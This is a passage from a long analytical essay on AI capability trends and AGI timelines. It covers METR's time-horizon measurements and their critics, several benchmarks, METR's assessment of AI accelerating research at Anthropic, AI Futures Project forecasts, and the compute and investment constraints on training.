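Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The curve has two unknowns, α and β, so any two points determine it. For GPT-5, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57.

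| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 25% |

The top rows only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Still, a model with a headline figure of more than two hours was dependable by office standards only on tasks of a few minutes. The difference grows when tasks depend on each other. If a job has ten steps and all must succeed, an agent that completes each step half the time will finish about one job in a thousand. At 80% a step, it will finish about one in nine.

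A model's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where running it again would help.

### From seven months to 3.6

On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested the available models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new tasks and 165 with the old ones. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

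The best models then began to solve METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult for METR to measure the limits of their abilities. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs.

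METR published results from a new set of harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) rounds the result up to a full working week. It also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the headline figure depends more on judgment than the early figures did.

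In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

### A month's work and a year's work

An American working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months.

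| 50% horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, every date in the third column would be about nine months later for 80% reliability.

The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster doubling since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, further growth requires more chips. The post therefore predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November result shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

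But even a 2,000-hour horizon would not establish AGI, because METR's tasks come from only a few technical fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in a field were a hundred times shorter than in software but doubled just as quickly, that field would be two years behind. If it doubled more slowly, the gap would keep growing.

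The human standard is also lower than it looks. METR compares the AI with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than with a colleague who has worked on it for years. The agent also starts every attempt afresh, so the tests can't show whether it could use in June what it learned in January. Critics have more reason to doubt this ability than any other. A year in most jobs consists of many short tasks, each a little easier because of the earlier ones, and METR rightly doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. But AGI might arrive well before the horizon reaches a year, because hardly any job includes a single task that long.

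### Objections to the graph

The harshest published criticism, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, is about the original task set. Witkin concludes that it "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Most of his argument concerns the times METR recorded for people. METR had roughly three successful attempts per task, from people it had recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for speed, so slow workers could earn more than fast ones who missed the bonus. The recruits also lacked context, and on problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. A five-hour task might therefore take someone with that context less than an hour.

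Witkin also thinks the tasks are too tidy. They involve no colleagues or competitors, a single mistake has serious consequences in few of them, and nothing changes while the agent is thinking. METR had scored its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR drew most of its tasks from a larger collection, in which about a third of the tasks had public solutions that models may have seen in training.

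The usual reply is that a consistent error in the human times would change the horizons but not the trend. Because the trend is exponential, such an error would only delay the dates above, by about eight months if every human time were five times too long and by 15 months if they were 18 times too long. Witkin answers that the error is probably not consistent. Expertise saves little time on a one-minute task but may save a great deal on a ten-hour one, so better measurements could reduce the human times most for long tasks and show slower progress.

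This is a good objection, and a later reanalysis answers part of it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had ignored failed human attempts, and including them made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so this omission had understated what the AI systems could do. But the check couldn't rule out that METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which could distort the doubling time.

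Developers might also train towards the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models in early 2025. Many were cybersecurity contests, and METR had published descriptions of them. A company could easily have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on similar contests, with little benefit elsewhere. This doesn't show that any company did so.

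Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. They don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but longer tasks may follow another pattern. A 200-hour task could be hardly more difficult for an AI than a 30-hour one, or far more difficult. The table of dates above assumes that neither happens.

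Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so claims that ability is growing exponentially have no firm meaning. He seems right about ability in general, but an employer who wants to know whether an AI can do a week-long task doesn't need a unit of intelligence, and hours are at least a unit people understand.

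A reader of Witkin's article suggested asking how much the graph should change our minds rather than whether it can be defended, which seems the better question. The graph is good evidence of very rapid progress on well-defined software tasks, even if its estimate of any one model's time horizon is several times too high or too low.

### Indexes, exams and proofs

Other measures also show rapid progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The best models gained 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 20 in the 14 months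 before it.

Whether progress has accelerated depends on the period and the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked which best predicted later results. Progress on the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and those models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it might have missed a change. It also cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, whose checkable answers suit reinforcement learning.

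Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects, from chemistry to law. It was written in early 2025 to be harder than MMLU, and the best model at its release scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the record was 44.7%, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools such as search. The last score is hard to compare with the others because the model used tools, but hardly anyone could answer so many specialist questions in so many fields. However, each question has a fixed answer, and very few jobs consist of answering such questions.

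A model may also score well on an exam partly because it saw the answers in training, but it can't have seen a proof of an open problem. After the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, OpenAI's models proved two more famous conjectures in October. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The other was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that problem for years, said in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

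Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight and not just more work. These proofs are the best evidence that current methods can produce new ideas, at least in mathematics. They also set a higher standard than any ordinary test could, since the best human specialists had tried and failed for decades. But a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts, so it shows what AI can do at its best but not how often it does that well. Mathematics is also the subject in which computers can most reliably check answers.

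### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November study also included work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new AI tests that METR's researchers could use. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar exercise in its earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, with arguments that people had already rated.

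Models improved somewhat at designing tests. METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. Two verbal grades are too few to extrapolate from, and Faisal notes that METR had only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

AI did much better on TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. It measures a similar-sounding skill, how well a researcher chooses experiments. Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, so it needed about 43% as much computation for the same progress. Models' efficiency on the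 test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The two results are compatible. An experiment in TasteVal may be open-ended, but it produces a number that shows whether the choice was good. A new test of AI has no such number, and its value depends on whether researchers learn something from it. How AI compares with people may therefore depend on whether the work has measurable results, rather than on whether it is routine or creative. Both findings come from small samples. TasteVal had 24 experts spread over eight problems, so one outstanding person could change the comparison considerably, and METR's result depends on the opinions of one organisation's staff.

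### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and co-authors at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model gets full credit only if it answers correctly every time, both when the question is repeated and when the details change slightly. Most other benchmarks reward a model for solving hard problems, and some count a success if any of several attempts works.

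The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to get four answers in a row right. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also a biased sample, since the researchers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. Even so, a model that can prove a famous conjecture should be able to count mugs. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, so the problem is partly perception rather than reasoning.

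An employer may care more about this result than about the proofs. Someone has to check the work of a system that fails unpredictably on easy questions, and checking can take as much time as the system saves.

### Tests and real work

The most direct check on these tests is how the same models do on work that people actually give them. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, then compared data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI with the horizons expected from METR's graph. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) found that at 80% reliability the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Faisal, Naam puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes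 at Google. Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic, which had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam derived his expected horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they are not METR's measurements. He estimated the best horizon at 80% reliability as 26.7 hours on 1 September. In November, METR found about the same figure for 50% reliability, on harder tasks.

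Critics also told Naam that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of the tasks can't be done by anyone, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the 94% horizon is only about a fifth of the 80% horizon, so that share of impossible tasks would explain a fivefold gap but leave a factor of six or more unexplained.

A constant gap of 33 to 41 times would delay progress on real work by about a year and a half at the current pace. More seriously, Naam found that the gap roughly tripled between June and October, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than the graph implied. Employees probably give harder tasks to better models, which would make real progress look slower than it is. But if the gap also grows on a fixed set of real tasks, the 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on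 tests, not on real work, and dates for AGI that depend on it are too early.

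## Observations of AI speeding up AI research

AI research is the kind of real work that matters most to these forecasts, because faster research would bring every later milestone closer. Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own claims about how much AI was helping. Then Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and let them interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

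### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released.

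Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On that guess, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica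 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reasons behind the 80% figure were also redacted, so the public evidence for the acceleration is much better than the public evidence for its cause.

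METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

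Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a high figure and a low one. Investors like rapid progress, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But a high figure could also put Anthropic over the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best earlier sustained rate and AI is a plausible cause.

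In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) contrasts this with the private version of Anthropic's report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold of two. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so a cutoff at exactly two is hard to apply.

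### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and through better methods, and AI has sped up only the methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. At twice the old pace, there are four halves to supply. Training compute still supplies one, so methods must supply three, and must therefore improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
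2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to provide the whole gain. It must speed up by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, more labour is needed just to maintain it, and Cotra puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10 times.

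The first two steps can be written as a formula:

labour uplift = (1 + (s − 1) / a)^(1/w)

Here s is the overall speed-up due to AI, a is the share of past progress that came from better methods, and w is the weight of labour in research. If s is 2 and a and w are both one half, the answer is 3², or 9. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Improvement of methods | Labour uplift |
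|---|---|---|
| Overall pace doubles, both shares one half | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| Methods supplied two thirds of past progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Labour has a weight of two thirds | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 3 times | 27 times |
| AI speeds up overall progress 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| AI speeds up overall progress 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

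The last row roughly matches the estimate with all developers' models, if AI caused 80% of that acceleration too. An uplift of 2.6 would still be impressive, but it is far below 10. The weight of labour matters just as much, and nobody has measured it well. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce experiments, and if it can't, no amount of labour would double the pace.

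Cotra's third step is the least certain, because it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and when the acceleration began. If the required uplift started at 6 and grew by 6% a month, it would reach 9.6 after eight months and 12 after a year. If ideas got no harder to find, it would stay at 6.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. That would usually achieve more than giving every researcher nine assistants, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, her simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year.

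### Self-reports and timed work

Cotra notes that her answer is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who say informally that internal models give them an uplift of about 12 times. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

METR demonstrated this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with it. They had overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). An error of the same size would turn Anthropic's 12 into 8, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error from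 different people using much better tools.

The slowdown result is out of date. METR continued the experiments with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, and probably some of the keenest AI users too. METR regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound. So the most careful method available becomes less reliable as the tools improve.

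Self-reports can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence for this, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

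Records of output don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that every standard economic model he tried still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about machine-written code, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

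Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that employees were doing four hours' work in each hour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. On Cotra's assumptions, those figures correspond to a labour uplift of 1.7 to 2.6, so Greenblatt's forecast is consistent with the doubts about a fourfold uplift. METR's estimate counts against both the forecast and the doubts.

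### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026, when it released Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its leading models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

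In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and AI would then be a major factor without any acceleration. Cotra's formula, run backwards, implies that if AI doubled researchers' output, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. An index could easily miss an effect this small, since METR's interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, is much wider. So Google's steady index is evidence against a tenfold uplift there, but it is compatible with a twofold one.

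Still, Kavukcuoglu's remarks are much weaker evidence than a measured index. The News International's account gives no figure for the speed-up, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind again

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reacted to METR's assessment more strongly than most. Its current forecasts concern two milestones beyond automated programming:

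- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

The first milestone doesn't amount to AGI, since such a system might be useless at law or teaching. The second requires more than AGI, which only has to match people.

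The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 it released a new model that predicted automated programming several years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before programming was fully automated. During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually has the team's earliest dates, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

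They infer from METR's figures that AI now speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The new date is based on several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
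| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs many simulations of the future with different assumptions and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. This method gives the earliest date, partly because it lets further automation speed up progress. The date moves later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because most of those that matched METR's estimate had been growing faster than that.

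The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them use data from Anthropic and two rely on what staff say about themselves. When fewer than one in 25 of the simulation's runs match an observation, the forecast comes entirely from the most extreme runs, and nobody chose the model's assumptions with those runs in mind. A result that surprising is a reason to question both the model and the observation.

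The team found fault with its model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. To its credit, it publishes its dates often enough for anyone to see them move. The forecast moved later by years in 2025 and earlier by years in 2026, so it will probably move again, and a plan that works only if 2027 is right would be a bad one. One reason the forecast might move later is the growing gap Naam found between METR's graph and real tasks at OpenAI.

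### A lasting acceleration or a single step

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the rough doubling of pace that came with reasoning models in 2024 occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which caused that acceleration, could also have caused Anthropic's a year later.

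METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the *current* acceleration, which contradicts this, but its reasons are redacted. METR also allows for other causes in late 2025, when the change began. One Anthropic researcher it quotes favours an explanation that METR could print only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

The recent gains could also be a one-time jump rather than a sustained acceleration. When Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its high scores might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can look like a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

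They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a step at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. He also noticed that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. He guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently.

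Even a real acceleration might not sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first link. He also takes it as evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks in the second link, which holds that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible. He therefore now expects fully automated AI research much sooner than before, but has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. His interpretation seems right, provided METR is correct about the cause.

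If METR's figures are sound, an AI developer can double its pace without faster growth in training compute. But the study covers only Anthropic. With no comparison, it can't show how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI, and it can't show that other developers will have the same experience. Google's report suggests that Google, at least, hasn't so far.

Six more months of data might not show whether progress is accelerating, but a full year probably would. On METR's current trend, Anthropic's index rises about 29 points a year. Over the next six months, it would gain about 15 points if that pace holds and about 17 if the pace doubles smoothly over the next year. One unusually good or bad model could hide that difference. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be easier to tell apart. By then, on the AI Futures Project's forecast, a superhuman AI researcher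 would probably already be at work.

Comparing companies could give an earlier answer. If coding agents are responsible, OpenAI should speed up a second time, and Google should speed up once its own agents are good enough. If reinforcement learning gave each company a single gain, OpenAI should stay on its present trend.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company. The company could restrict randomly chosen research teams to last year's models for three months, then compare how much computation their discoveries save with how much the other teams' discoveries save. This would slow some of the company's research, and the comparison would be less accurate because teams borrow one another's ideas. But even a small experiment would test whether AI is causing the acceleration, and the company could publish the ratio of the two groups' computational savings without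 revealing the discoveries.

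## The case that economics will settle the question

Faster research is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. With sums like these involved, it is tempting to say that economics, rather than science, will decide when AGI arrives. That suggestion mixes four claims, which come from different people:

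- Resources set the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI bases many of its forecasts on this claim.
- Incentives decide whether anyone builds a general system at all. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the best-known argument that a collection of specialised services might do instead.
- Cost decides when AGI matters. The Forecasting Research Institute put a version of this into its definition of AGI, which limits the running cost to five times that of human labour.
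- Money can serve as the test of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly wrote such a test into a contract.

### What power and chips allow

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. That rate would take the largest training run from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁹, which is as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It estimated the largest run possible under each of four limits.

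| Limit | What a developer could have by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments, or their equivalent in images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | About nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

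The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts when the estimate was made.

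Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, with electricity likely to run short first and chips second. It did not try to settle whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would need.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, also concludes that the trend can last until then. However, one of its figures points to a limit soon afterwards. The total computing power of the world's AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than the computing power used by the largest training runs. The runs could grow faster than the supply because each used only about 2.5% of it. If they keep growing fourfold a year, that share will reach 40% after five years, the most a single run could get according to the 2024 analysis. Training runs could then grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.

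In another analysis, Epoch AI expects a slowdown sooner, because larger projects take longer to finish. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of waiting. Investors who want to see a return before they pay for the next step therefore wait longer each time, and a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

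### Commitments and revenue

Investors in 2026 have been less cautious than that argument assumes. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. In July, Bloomberg had counted about $2.4 trillion for the same companies excluding Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

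The $3 trillion includes about $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Not all of it is for data centres, since Meta's figure includes consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for content. Some of the leases last 30 years. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data centre leases that have not started, which would cost about $13 billion a year if Meta paid for them evenly over 30 years. A smaller but firmer figure is the $1.1 trillion or so that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have already spent since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026).

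The commitments make a sudden stop less likely, since the companies would still have to pay for much of the capacity. Murugaboopathy, reporting for Reuters in August, warned that such leases are hard to get out of if demand falls short. But that would hurt shareholders more than AI developers, who might be able to rent unwanted computers cheaply.

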